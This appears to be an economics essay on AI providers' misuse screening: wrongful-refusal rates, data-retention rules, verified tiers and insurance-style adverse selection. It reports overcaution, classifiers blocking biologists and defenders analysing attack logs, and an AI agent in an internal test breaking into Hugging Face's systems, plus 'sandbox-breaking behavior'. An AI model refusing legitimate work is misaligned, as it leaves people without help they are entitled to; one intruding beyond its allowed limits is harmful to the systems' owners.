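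Anthropic chose to block almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. The company explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it accepted many wrongful refusals in biology in order to serve everyone else sooner. It also keeps a deliberate safety margin, blocking some requests that resemble dangerous ones even though they are very probably harmless. A biology teacher whose request falls inside this margin is refused just as if the classifier had made a mistake.

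Since then Anthropic has mostly reduced the blocks, though not steadily:

| Date in 2026 | Change in Claude Fable's safeguards |
|---|---|
| July | A new cyber classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding |
| August | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model |
| September | Fable 5.1 has 60% fewer wrongful blocks in cybersecurity |
| November | Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 overall, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology |

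Anthropic admitted the July setback when it redeployed Fable 5, and it announced the September improvement in *Made with Fable 5.1*. The November figures come from early testing reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They count all blocks, including correct ones, so they can't be used to calculate a wrongful-refusal rate. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research and security work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems.

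A provider can sometimes refuse fewer legitimate customers without weakening protection by improving its check. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models handled genetic sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins. Haiku 4.5 refused none of either kind. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxin sequences, which is close enough to Sonnet's rate that the difference could be chance, but only 6.6% of the harmless ones.

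Hiding a safeguard from customers is another way to reduce wrongful refusals, but it gives them reason to doubt every answer because they can't tell which ones have been made worse. Anthropic originally planned to secretly degrade Fable's answers when a customer appeared to be using it to develop a competing type of model. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their results, and the company switched to visible blocks within about a day. In an explanation reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because customers can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target and catch fewer innocent people. The company conceded that choosing a hidden safeguard was "the wrong tradeoff".

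A wrongful refusal hurts the customer first, but the provider may lose future sales. Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Perla's company profits when customers use several models, and one founder's impression can't establish how many users left Claude.

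### Refused during an emergency

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. To find out what the agent had done, the company's security team needed to analyse attack logs containing more than 17,000 events. The team first sent them to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that the safeguards could not tell people responding to an attack from the attacker.

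The team then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and other credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

GLM-5.2 helped investigators understand the attack on Hugging Face, and so may have helped them identify which credentials to replace. Hugging Face's own account does not support the common claim that the model stopped the attack. A separate system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had already detected the intrusion. Hugging Face removed the intruder by closing the security holes, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials.

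Hugging Face complained that safeguards on hosted models had blocked the defenders while the attacker was under no such restriction. It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its experience on to the providers.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left off the classifiers it uses for customers. Identity checks could not have prevented the attack, because no customer was involved.

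A verified tier could probably have helped the investigators. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber already existed, but OpenAI brought Hugging Face into it only after the incident. Hugging Face did not name the providers that had refused its requests, so OpenAI may not have been among them. Even with approval, the investigators might have had some requests blocked, because the logs were full of real attack commands and OpenAI still blocks some ambiguous requests from verified customers. They would also have needed approval in advance, since a company under attack can't wait for someone to review its application.

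Hugging Face could switch models because it had the hardware and staff to run a large one. A hospital or a small software company might have waited longer for answers, leaving its patients or users exposed. A check meant to reduce harm to third parties can therefore increase that harm by delaying a defender.

### Giving up zero data retention

Hugging Face also benefited from running GLM-5.2 itself because the attack data and credentials stayed on its systems. Banks, hospitals and law firms have similar reasons to control where their data goes. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which an AI provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. These contracts make misuse harder to detect because the provider cannot compare new requests with earlier ones.

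In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or security tools in another. Together, the two conversations might be signs of an attack.

From June 2026, Anthropic required customer data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for at least 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that sold the models, so customers could not avoid it by buying through Amazon or Google. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* listed reducing false positives, or wrongful refusals, among the stated purposes, along with catching new jailbreaks and misuse spread over several requests. Customers were in effect giving up some privacy for more accurate checks.

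Many regulated businesses could not accept data retention for screening as a condition of access. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described the work of adding another company that holds sensitive data, including notifying clients, changing contracts and arranging audits. Some customers also had rules about who could read legal material or reports on drug safety. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the requirement had kept banks, healthcare organisations and law firms from adopting the models.

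In a risk report quoted by Axios in August, Anthropic had called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but acknowledged "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI was by then testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Customers could keep the data on their own machines, or OpenAI could store it in encrypted form while the customer held the keys. OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal, without the requests or answers behind it.

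In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Businesses can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software checks it for signs of serious misuse and warns the customer's staff. Anthropic pays to develop the system and doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud providers to store and move the data.

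Sending warnings to the customer should work well when an outsider steals an employee's password, one of Anthropic's stated concerns. It seems less suited to a customer who is dishonest from the start. If the business has opted for fully automated review, the people reading a warning could be the ones who caused it. This weakness may matter little while the system mainly serves established companies, since other safeguards still apply and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals.

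Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention and, at least temporarily, gave up the monitoring across their sessions that it had called essential. Everyone else still had to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that Fable 5.1 is not available with zero retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorised it.

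### Turning away whole groups

A provider can avoid checking individuals by excluding everyone in a category, but it then loses all the legitimate customers in that category. Anthropic, for example, excludes companies owned from unsupported regions. The size of the Russian market for platforms offering foreign AI models is a poor measure of what Anthropic loses, because it covers many developers' models and includes the platforms' own charges. Some of the money may also reach the developers, since the platforms have to get access from somebody.

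In August Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because virology, toxicology and molecular design all triggered its biology safeguards. The safeguards therefore excluded customers by profession, including drug companies that might have spent heavily on the model and had given no sign of bad intent. Anthropic has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which organisations can apply for less restricted models. Reviewing applicants adds a cost, but the programme lets Anthropic sell to laboratories that the general safeguards turn away.

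When a provider excludes a customer, it loses the profit it would have made, which is smaller than the revenue because serving the customer uses expensive computing power. A provider that is short of computing power can sell the freed capacity to someone else, so turning away a group may cost it little for the time being. An excluded laboratory still has to use a weaker model or find another supplier.

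## Which customers leave when a less screened rival enters?

Misusers have a reason to move to a rival that doesn't screen its customers, and some legitimate customers will follow if the rival is cheaper or less trouble. But the rival may have to pay for part of the harm misusers do, and it can recover that money only from its customers. Economists explained this kind of sorting in insurance markets in the 1970s. Applied to AI, their theory implies that the rival can end up charging more than the provider that screens, but only if the rival pays for enough of the harm.

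### How an insurer loses its safest customers

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models a market in which buyers know their own chance of an accident and insurers do not. Buyers dislike risk, differ only in their chance of an accident, and can each hold only one policy. New insurers can enter freely, so competition removes any lasting profit. Insurers set both the amount of cover and its price.

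A rival can exploit this. Suppose half of all buyers have a 10% chance of losing $1,000 and the other half have a 30% chance. Full cover costs an insurer $100 on average for a low-risk buyer and $300 for a high-risk one, so an insurer selling to everyone at one price has to charge $200 to break even, which is twice what a low-risk buyer costs.

A rival now offers to cover half the loss for $70. A low-risk buyer who switches saves $130 and takes on a 10% chance of losing $500, which costs $50 on average. Most will switch unless they are very averse to risk. A high-risk buyer would also save $130, but the 30% chance of losing $500 would cost $150 on average, so that buyer stays with the first insurer. The rival makes an average of $20 on each customer. The first insurer now has only high-risk buyers, who each pay $200 and cost $300 on average. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that in their model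 a rival can always design an offer like this, so a single policy for everyone can't last.

The half-cover policy will not last either. Once full cover costs $300, high-risk buyers can save $230 by switching to half cover, and many will. To keep them out, the rival has to reduce its cover until they would rather pay $300 for full cover. If the market settles at all, high-risk buyers end up with full cover at a high price, and low-risk buyers end up with thin cover at a low price. Low-risk buyers are then worse off than they would be in a market of their own, where they could buy full cover for $100, and high-risk buyers are no better off.

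A seller can offer a menu and learn about buyers from what they choose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called this "screening through self-selection" when it explained Stiglitz's share of that year's Nobel prize in economics. With a passport check, the provider instead seeks the information directly. But the check also causes self-selection, because some misusers will not apply if they expect to be caught.

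The nearest equivalent of thin cover in AI is an offer with a drawback that bothers misusers much more than legitimate customers. The drawback could be a refusal to write attack code or a passport check at sign-up. If the analogy holds, legitimate customers should accept the drawback in return for a lower price, and misusers should choose offers without it.

The analogy also suggests that adverse selection threatens screening less than it threatens generous insurance. Insurers cut cover because the people who want it most cost the most to insure. Chan (2026) argues similarly in *Risk Design* that competition penalises insurance plans for including services to prevent illness or accidents when high-risk buyers value those services more, but not merely because the services lower the insurer's claims. Misusers dislike identity checks, so a provider that pays for some of the harm they cause should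 want to require the checks.

### When no set of offers is stable

Even the pair of insurance policies can fail when high-risk buyers are rare. If only one buyer in 100 is high-risk, full cover for everyone costs $102 per buyer. Low-risk buyers would much rather pay that than have a thin policy, so an insurer that offers full cover to all can win the whole market. Another insurer can then undercut it with a slightly thinner policy, as before. The market therefore has no equilibrium, meaning no set of offers that survives when insurers are free to add others.

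Rothschild and Stiglitz found that this happens when low-risk buyers lose little by sharing a policy with high-risk ones, or lose a lot by separating from them. In the AI market, the loss from sharing is the subsidy that legitimate customers pay to cover misusers, and it depends on more than the number of misusers. Misusers are presumably a small minority of customers, but a few can do so much damage that each legitimate customer still pays a noticeable subsidy, if the provider bears part of that damage.

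Trading can continue in a market without an equilibrium in this sense, though companies might keep changing their terms. Later theorists found ways to restore a stable outcome. In Wilson's version, which Rothschild and Stiglitz discuss, an insurer expects its competitors to withdraw any policy that starts losing money. If the insurer lures low-risk buyers away from a shared policy, its competitors will withdraw that policy, and the high-risk buyers will follow and make the new policy unprofitable. Expecting this, the insurer doesn't try, so the shared policy can survive. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought this foresight more plausible in a monopoly or a market with a few large firms. If so, shared offers should last longer among the few leading AI developers than among the many companies that host open-weight models.

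Some forty years later, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko dropped the assumption that each buyer holds only one policy. They found that an equilibrium always exists when insurers and buyers can choose what to disclose. In that equilibrium, everyone buys the same policy, and high-risk buyers secretly buy a second one to add to it. This model may be closer to the AI market, where a customer can hold accounts with several providers and none sees the others' records.

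The 1976 model is therefore better at predicting which customers choose which provider than at predicting exact terms. Einav and colleagues note that most empirical research on insurance still follows Akerlof in treating the product as fixed, partly because the Rothschild and Stiglitz model becomes hard to work with once buyers differ in more than one way. AI customers differ in wealth, skill, patience and taste for privacy, as well as in the harm they might cause.

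### Why charging more may not help

A provider could skip the checks and raise its price to cover the harm. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, explained why banks often can't do the equivalent. They start from the fact that a borrower who goes bankrupt doesn't repay in full, so a high interest rate does less to deter someone who is likely to default.

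In another invented example, ten people each want to borrow $100. Nine have safe projects that will return $120. The tenth has a gamble that returns $240 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it also returns $120 on average. At 18% interest all ten borrow. The safe borrowers repay $118 each and the gambler repays $118 half the time, so the bank gets back $112.10 per loan on average. At 22% the safe borrowers would owe $122, more than their projects earn, so they drop out. The gambler still applies, because the bank takes the loss if the project fails. The bank now gets back only $61 per loan on average.

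The bank therefore does better to keep the rate at 18% and, if it runs short of money, turn some applicants away even if they offer to pay more. The rejected applicants may look exactly like the successful ones. Stiglitz and Weiss called this credit rationing. They also found that demanding more collateral can backfire past a certain point. A more burdensome identity check could also backfire for an AI provider if it puts off legitimate applicants faster than it catches misusers.

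Whether a higher price would drive away misusers while keeping legitimate customers depends on which group is willing to pay more. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) shows this in a model of online platforms that serve both safe and harmful businesses. If harmful businesses gain less from the platform than safe ones do, after paying for any harm they are liable for, a higher price can drive them out while the safe ones stay. The platform would lose their fees, so it may prefer to keep the price low and serve both. If harmful businesses gain more, a price high enough to deter them would deter the safe ones first, and the platform can only remove them by finding and blocking them. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) similarly warned that accountants and lawyers who raise their fees to cover the cost of clients' fraud may drive out only the law-abiding clients.

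AI misusers probably differ in how much they care about price. A bored teenager may give up when a free trial ends, but a few dollars will not deter a ransomware gang expecting a large payment, a state-backed group, or someone using a stolen credit card. The misusers who can do the most damage are likely to be among those who care least about price.

The lending result also has limits. *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz 1995) acknowledges that, as other economists had shown, the rationing in the 1981 model disappears if entrepreneurs can sell shares in their projects instead of borrowing. The rationing depends on loan terms that let the borrower keep the gains from a gamble while the lender takes much of the loss. AI customers aren't borrowing, so only a simpler warning applies to them, that a price rise can change who stays. That warning has to be checked against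 how real misusers behave.

### When does a check pay for itself?

The following example and its numbers are invented. A provider has 1,000 applicants, of whom 10 are misusers. Serving a customer costs $10. Each misuser who gets access does $2,000 of harm, nearly all of it to other people. A check costs $1 per applicant, catches 90% of misusers and wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate customers. Competition forces the provider to charge a price that just covers its costs.

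Suppose first that the provider bears 10% of the harm. Without a check, it spends $10,000 on service and $2,000 on harm, so it has to charge each customer $12.00. With the check, one misuser and about 970 legitimate customers get in, and the provider spends $1,000 on checks, $9,712 on service and $200 on harm. That comes to $11.24 per customer, so the provider that screens can charge less.

If the provider bears only 2% of the harm, it needs to charge $11.07 with the check but only $10.40 without it. The check catches misusers as well as before, but a provider that uses it now loses customers to a cheaper rival. The two prices are equal when the provider bears about 5.7% of the harm.

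| Seller's share of harm | Price without a check | Price with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.00 | $11.03 |
| 2% | $10.40 | $11.07 |
| about 5.7% | $11.15 | $11.15 |
| 10% | $12.00 | $11.24 |
| 50% | $20.00 | $12.06 |

In the table, the provider recovers the $1 cost of a check if it bears more than about 5.6% of the harm from misuse. One applicant in 100 is a misuser and the check catches 90% of them, so each check stops 0.009 misusers on average. Each misuser would have done $2,000 of harm, so each check prevents $18 of harm, and the provider saves $1 if it bears one eighteenth of that. The exact threshold is slightly higher because the check also leaves fewer customers to divide the cost among.

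Customers also care about their own trouble. Suppose the check takes time and privacy that an applicant values at 50 cents, and a legitimate customer who is wrongly refused loses $10 of benefit. With a 2% chance of refusal, that adds 20 cents per applicant. The provider's saving now has to cover $1.70 instead of $1. In general, screening pays when:

**seller's share × misuser share × detection rate × harm per misuser > cost of the check + friction + expected loss from wrongful refusals**

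At a 10% share, the left side is $1.80 and the right side is $1.70, so screening barely survives. If the average applicant would pay 70 cents to avoid the friction, screening would fail, even though the provider's accounts would still show the check saving money.

This rule is an adaptation, but Hua and Spier derived something close to its left side. In their model, when price can't deter harmful businesses, a platform looks for them only if each one costs the platform more in liability than it pays in fees. Their threshold is lower than the one here because their platform can start with a tiny amount of checking at almost no cost, whereas the provider in this example must buy a $1 check for every customer or check no one. They also found that wrongful refusals weaken the incentive to check, because the platform loses the fees of the safe businesses it turns away.

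For the public, the check is worth far more than it costs, whatever the provider's share. It stops nine misusers who would have done $18,000 of harm, and it costs about $1,700: $1,000 for the checks, $500 of friction and about $200 for the 20 or so people wrongly refused. This assumes the nine don't do the same harm with another provider's model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that a provider's power to refuse clients is limited if they can turn to less scrupulous services. If refusal does stop the nine, then at any share below the threshold, the provider drops a useful check because it pays for the check but gets too little of the benefit.

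In Hua and Spier's model of competing platforms, the people at risk also choose which platform to use. Platforms therefore compete to protect them, and fierce competition can even lead to too much checking. But a hospital that a hacker attacks with an AI model usually has no say in which provider the hacker uses, so competition may not reward safer AI companies in the same way.

### What happens to the rival's price

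The prices in the table assume that each provider faces the same mix of applicants. The mix changes when customers can choose between providers. Suppose a rival enters with the same model and no check, and also bears 10% of the harm. All 10 misusers move to it, along with 200 legitimate customers who dislike the check. Service costs the rival $2,100 and its share of the harm costs $2,000, so it has to charge each of its 210 customers $19.52 to break even.

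The screening provider has lost a fifth of its customers but all of its misusers. Its remaining 790 applicants cost it $11.02 for each one it accepts. The 200 who left now pay $8.50 extra to avoid the check, and most would presumably go back. If half of them did, the rival's price would rise to $28.18, and more would leave. The rival would lose its best customers at each step, as Akerlof's used-car market loses its best cars.

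All of this depends on the rival's share of the harm, not the first provider's. If the rival bears only 2%, it can charge $11.90 with the same 210 customers, and it becomes the cheaper of the two once it attracts more than 382 legitimate customers. If it bears none, it can charge $10 however many misusers it serves, so a bad mix of customers is no disadvantage.

A large developer and an obscure host could easily differ in this way. The developer might bear 10% of the harm, while the host bears almost none. The developer's share gives it a strong reason to screen, but doesn't stop the host from undercutting it by $1.02 plus the friction of the check. The developer would then lose its misusers, along with the legitimate customers who care most about price and convenience.

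If checks drive away every misuser, the provider has a reason to stop checking. It is paying to check 790 applicants and catching nobody, and could save about $1 per customer by stopping, but the misusers would return when they found out. Li and Shimer (2025), in *Screening with Price and Data*, found this problem in a model of lending in which a lender can't promise in advance to use its data. If only good borrowers applied, the lender would stop checking them and bad borrowers would come back. The lender therefore keeps checking only if some bad borrowers still apply. An AI provider that wants to deter misusers has to convince them that it will keep checking even when it catches nobody, perhaps by publishing a fixed policy.

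For the same reason, the number of misusers caught and the amount of harm done by customers who pass are both poor measures of how well a check works. Li and Shimer fitted their model to Upstart, an online lender that uses unusual data to judge borrowers. Upstart had a default rate of 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for simulated traditional banks with worse data, because its better data let it profit from a riskier group of applicants. A simulated lender with even better data had the lowest rate, 3.7%, so better data can either raise or lower defaults. An AI provider with excellent checks might likewise open its strongest models to riskier professions and end up with more misuse than a provider that turned those professions away.

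### Selling most customers a limited model

A rival can attract legitimate customers without dropping the check by selling a limited model, with the dangerous abilities removed or blocked. In the earlier example, the unscreened provider charges $12 at a 10% share of harm. Suppose a rival offers a limited version for $10. Misusers have no use for it, but most legitimate customers rarely need the missing abilities and value the limited model at only $1 less than the full one. These customers switch because they save $2 and give up only $1 in value.

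This is cream-skimming, and it resembles the half-cover insurance policy. Customers who lose $1 of value from the limitation also do better with the limited model than with the provider that checks everyone. That provider charges $11.24, so they come out 24 cents ahead even before counting the trouble of the check. They don't have to prove anything, because misusers don't want the limited model.

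The customers who stay are those who need the full model. Suppose they are the 10 misusers and the 50 defenders, who test software for weaknesses or study dangerous viruses for a living. The provider now has only 60 customers to cover $2,000 of harm, so its price rises from $12 to $43.33. Some defenders will stop buying at that price, leaving misusers as a larger share of the customers.

Screening is now much more valuable because one applicant in six is a misuser, up from one in 100. Each $1 check therefore saves the provider $30 instead of $1.80. Checking 60 applicants costs $60. One misuser and 49 defenders pass, and the price falls to $15.20. A defender will pay that price if the full model's extra value to them over the limited one is more than $5.20 plus the trouble of the check.

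The result is two products, a limited model for anyone and a full model for people who pass a check. Competition can therefore push providers towards a verified tier even if nobody planned one. With this tier, providers check only the people most likely to be misusers. In the example, the provider checks 60 people instead of 1,000 and wrongly refuses one defender instead of about 20 legitimate customers.

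Once the customers have separated, a check on the full model is worth buying even for a provider with little at stake. At a 2% share of harm, the full model would cost $16.67 without a check and $12.00 with one. But at that share the customers might never separate, because the unscreened full model costs only $10.40 when everyone buys it, and few people would give up $1 of usefulness to save 40 cents. For customers to separate, ordinary customers must lose less from the limitation than they pay to subsidize misusers.

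Anthropic's products have roughly this structure, with Fable as the limited model and Mythos as the verified tier. The safeguards on the original Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of sessions, so most customers presumably lost little. Biologists, who correspond to the defenders in the example, lost a great deal.

The prices fit the example less well. Its verified tier costs over 50% more than its limited one, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. This may be because reviewing an organisation costs little compared with what it later spends. Anthropic may also be using profits from Fable to subsidise Mythos. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that an insurer selling two policies can sometimes use the profit on one to cover the loss on the other and beat competitors whose policies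 must each break even.

A provider may also want a verified tier for reasons unrelated to misuse. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models how a company that controls a leading AI model could disadvantage other businesses by restricting their access to it. It argues that profits from a restricted tier last longer than those from ordinary models, because competitors in the ordinary market can't erode them. A verified tier is therefore weak evidence that its provider is worried about harm.

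Companies can also limit how customers use the full model by building it into a narrower product. Help Net Security reported that large businesses can use Mythos 5.2 without joining Anthropic's verification programme for security work if they use it through Claude Security, a service that scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether they are fixed. A software owner gets most of what it needs from such a service. An intruder who wants help breaking into a live network gets much less, though a scanner could still reveal flaws in software whose code is public.

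The two methods of sorting can make each other more wasteful. *Collateral, Information and Welfare* (Dosis and Lashkarbolookie, 2025) models competition between a lender that uses data to recognise good borrowers and a bank that asks for collateral. As the lender's data improves, the bank offers more attractive loans that require more collateral, which is wasteful because the assets are worth more to the borrower than to the bank. In some cases the extra waste outweighs the benefit of better data. By analogy, better identity checks at one AI provider might lead a rival to cut its price and limit its model further. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

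### How much depends on the invented numbers

The check in the example is probably unrealistically accurate. Li and Shimer measure the quality of a lender's data by how often a randomly chosen good borrower scores better than a randomly chosen bad one, which would be 50% of the time if scores were random. They report about 60% for banks that rely only on credit reports and nearly 90% for some lenders with very rich data. On the curve they use to describe lenders, a check that catches 90% of misusers and refuses only 2% of legitimate customers would score about 99%.

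At 90%, the same curve gives much worse choices. To catch 90% of misusers, a provider would have to refuse about 23% of its legitimate applicants. If it refused only 2% of them, it would catch just 17% of misusers, and each $1 check would save it 33 cents, so screening everyone would lose money at a 10% share of harm. The weaker check would still be good enough for the verified tier, where the provider could charge $16.55 instead of $43.33 even after refusing 23% of the defenders. Misusers may be easier or harder to recognise than bad borrowers, but lenders have had far more practice at screening than AI providers.

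A verified tier also depends on good safeguards in the limited model that everyone else uses, and these may be weaker than the example assumes. If half the misusers could still get what they wanted from the limited model, perhaps by splitting a project into innocent-looking requests, its price would rise to about $11.06. Ordinary customers would then save only 94 cents by giving up $1 of usefulness, so they would stay with the full model.

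Nobody knows the true harm per misuser or how many misusers there are. The 5.7% threshold assumes an average harm of $2,000 and one misuser per 100 applicants, which means a misuser has to cost the provider about $115 to justify checking everyone. The provider would have to bear only 0.6% of the harm if the average were $20,000, but 57% if it were $200. If only one in 10,000 applicants were a misuser, each would have to cost the provider over $11,000. Most misusers may do little harm while a very few could cause a disaster. A small company can't pay for a disaster whatever the law requires, so it would bear only a tiny share of the worst harm.

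The example also assumes that competition removes all profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches the same result for AI providers if customers can switch freely, but treats some difficulty in switching as necessary for a realistic model. Profits give a provider money to spend on checks, but they also increase what it loses by refusing a customer. If the provider in the example could charge a fixed $15, it would need to bear 6.4% of the harm before the check paid for itself. At $60, that share would rise to 13.6%.

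A better model also lets a provider afford screening, but it doesn't give the provider a reason to screen. At a 2% share, a provider that screens has to charge 67 cents more than one that doesn't. Customers will pay the difference if its model is enough of an improvement, and a lead of a few months over open-weight rivals may well be worth that much to a business. But the provider could earn more by selling the same model without the check.

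Raising the price could worsen the problem for a provider that doesn't screen customers, as Stiglitz and Weiss would predict, if misusers are the last to leave. If the provider lost 300 legitimate customers and no misusers, the cost of harm would rise from $2.00 to $2.86 per remaining customer. If a higher price mainly drove off misusers, the provider could manage without checks. The case for screening is therefore strongest against misusers who can afford the higher price.

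Finally, the example sorts customers into a few groups, while real customers range from harmless to very dangerous with no clear gaps. Rothschild and Stiglitz reported that their model never has an equilibrium when risks are continuous, because some customers are always similar enough to be worth grouping together. AI providers can offer only a few tiers, and each boundary will put some legitimate customers on the wrong side. Those near the boundary have the most to gain from a rival that draws it somewhere else.

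## What happens when a refused customer can go to another provider?

When a provider refuses a misuser, the public is safer only if the misuser gives up or finds nothing as useful elsewhere. Displacement is the movement of a refused misuser to another provider that can serve the same purpose. Banks have a similar problem, since a borrower who fails one bank's credit check can apply to another. Economists have studied how this affects which customers each bank ends up with.

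### Another provider, another chance

Thorsten Broecker's *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (1990) models banks that each test their applicants and sometimes make mistakes. The tests are independent, so one bank's mistake about a borrower doesn't make the next bank more likely to repeat it. Applicants start with the bank that charges least and, if it rejects them, move on to the next cheapest. A bad borrower needs only one bank to make a mistake, so each extra bank gives them another chance at a loan. As the number of banks grows, the average borrower who gets a loan becomes less likely to repay, even though no bank has relaxed its test.

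If each AI provider's check independently catches 90% of misusers, a misuser who applies to *n* providers has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of getting access from at least one. That chance is 10% with one provider, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

In the invented example from the previous section, 10 of 1,000 applicants are misusers and the check wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate customers. With one provider, about one accepted customer in 970 is a misuser. If refused applicants keep trying other providers until one accepts them, the share rises to one in 243 with five providers and one in 153 with ten. Legitimate customers also benefit from reapplying, because the chance that two independent checks both wrongly refuse the same person is 0.04%.

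The effect is worst for a provider whose applicants have mostly been refused elsewhere. The first provider in the example turns away 9 misusers and about 20 legitimate customers. If they all apply to a second provider, nearly a third of these applicants will be misusers. *Should lenders be able to observe who recently accessed a credit report?* (Eccles and Siciliani, 2022) describes this effect among banks as a "winner's curse". When a bank approves a borrower whom its competitors turned down, it may have overestimated that borrower. Banks with less information than their competitors suffer most. They can check for failed applications if a credit register records them, but an AI provider usually can't see whom its rivals have refused.

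Borrowers in Eccles and Siciliani's model don't know whether they are good risks, so they learn something from a rejection. AI misusers already know what they are planning, so many will go straight to the provider with the weakest check, and stricter providers will never have a chance to refuse them.

### When providers make the same mistakes

AI providers' checks are unlikely to be fully independent. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Persona, a forged passport that fools one company may well fool the other. If every provider used exactly the same check, a misuser's chance of getting in would stay at 10% however many providers there were. The misusers who passed could then use every provider, and a legitimate customer who was refused would have nowhere else to go.

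Misusers also differ in how well they deceive. Suppose that a fifth of them are skilled and pass each check 46% of the time, while the rest pass 1% of the time. The average pass rate is still 10%, but extra providers now mainly help the skilled misusers, most of whom gain access after a few attempts.

| Number of providers | Chance of getting in somewhere: independent checks, equal skill | Independent checks, unequal skill | Identical checks |
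|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% | 10% |

When there are five providers and misusers differ in skill, 83% of the misusers who get in are skilled. The skilled misusers are probably also the most dangerous, so the lower percentage may overstate how much safer the public is.

Providers also differ in how well they screen customers. *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025) models lenders who choose how much to invest in screening. In the model, both good and bad borrowers can be hard to assess. A good borrower may have irregular paperwork, while a bad one may have documents that look flawless to an unskilled lender. The AI equivalents might be an independent security researcher with no employer to vouch for them and a state-backed group with a convincing front company.

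Farboodi and colleagues assume that lenders' mistakes fully overlap, so that any bad borrower who fools a skilled lender would also fool a less skilled one. If AI providers' mistakes overlapped in the same way, a misuser's chance of getting in somewhere would depend only on the weakest check. If four providers catch 95% of misusers and a fifth catches 50%, half of all misusers would get in, even if the four strict providers improved to 99%. If the checks were independent, the same improvement would reduce the share who get in only from 59% to 52%. In either case, every misuser would get in if the fifth provider had no check.

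The model's lending market has three parts. Some lenders do little screening, offer a low interest rate and reject anyone they can't assess. Others invest heavily in screening and charge more, especially to good borrowers who are hard to recognise. The rest lend to anybody and charge the highest rate to cover their many defaults. An AI provider that doesn't screen has no such losses to cover if it bears little of the harm, and in practice misusers can pay less for an open-weight model that refuses almost nothing. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for either of the two closed Claude models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched.

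### Why a growing market weakens checks

A lender worries less about its rivals' rejects when they are a small share of its applicants. *Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) shows how this can loosen standards. In the model, each bank knows its own past borrowers but can't tell whether a stranger is new to the market or was turned down by a bank that had lent to them before. Banks protect themselves by demanding collateral when most strangers are rejects. If many are new, the average stranger is a better risk, and a bank can win customers by dropping the collateral requirement. Lending then expands, and the banks' loans become riskier.

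The invented example shows how the same thing could happen in AI. A provider that bears 2% of the harm receives the 29 people a rival has refused and 1,000 new applicants, 1% of whom are misusers. About 1.8% of all its applicants are then misusers, so a $1 check saves it only 66 cents. If it had only 100 new applicants, nearly 8% of all its applicants would be misusers and the same check would save $2.79. The provider would therefore skip the check while the market was growing fast and adopt it once growth slowed.

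If the AI market behaves like this, providers will have the least reason to check customers when demand is growing fastest, and more reason once growth slows. This prediction is less certain for AI providers than for banks, because an AI provider may not notice that its applicants have become more dangerous.

### What a refusal is worth

Refusing a misuser prevents only the harm that they don't go on to do through another provider. Let *H* be the harm a misuser would do with one provider's model, *d* the fraction of *H* that would still happen through another provider, and *s* the first provider's share of the harm.

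**harm prevented by a refusal = H × (1 − d)**

**provider's saving from a refusal = H × s**

The second formula leaves out displacement because the provider saves the same amount wherever the misuser goes. The provider may therefore have too much or too little reason to screen.

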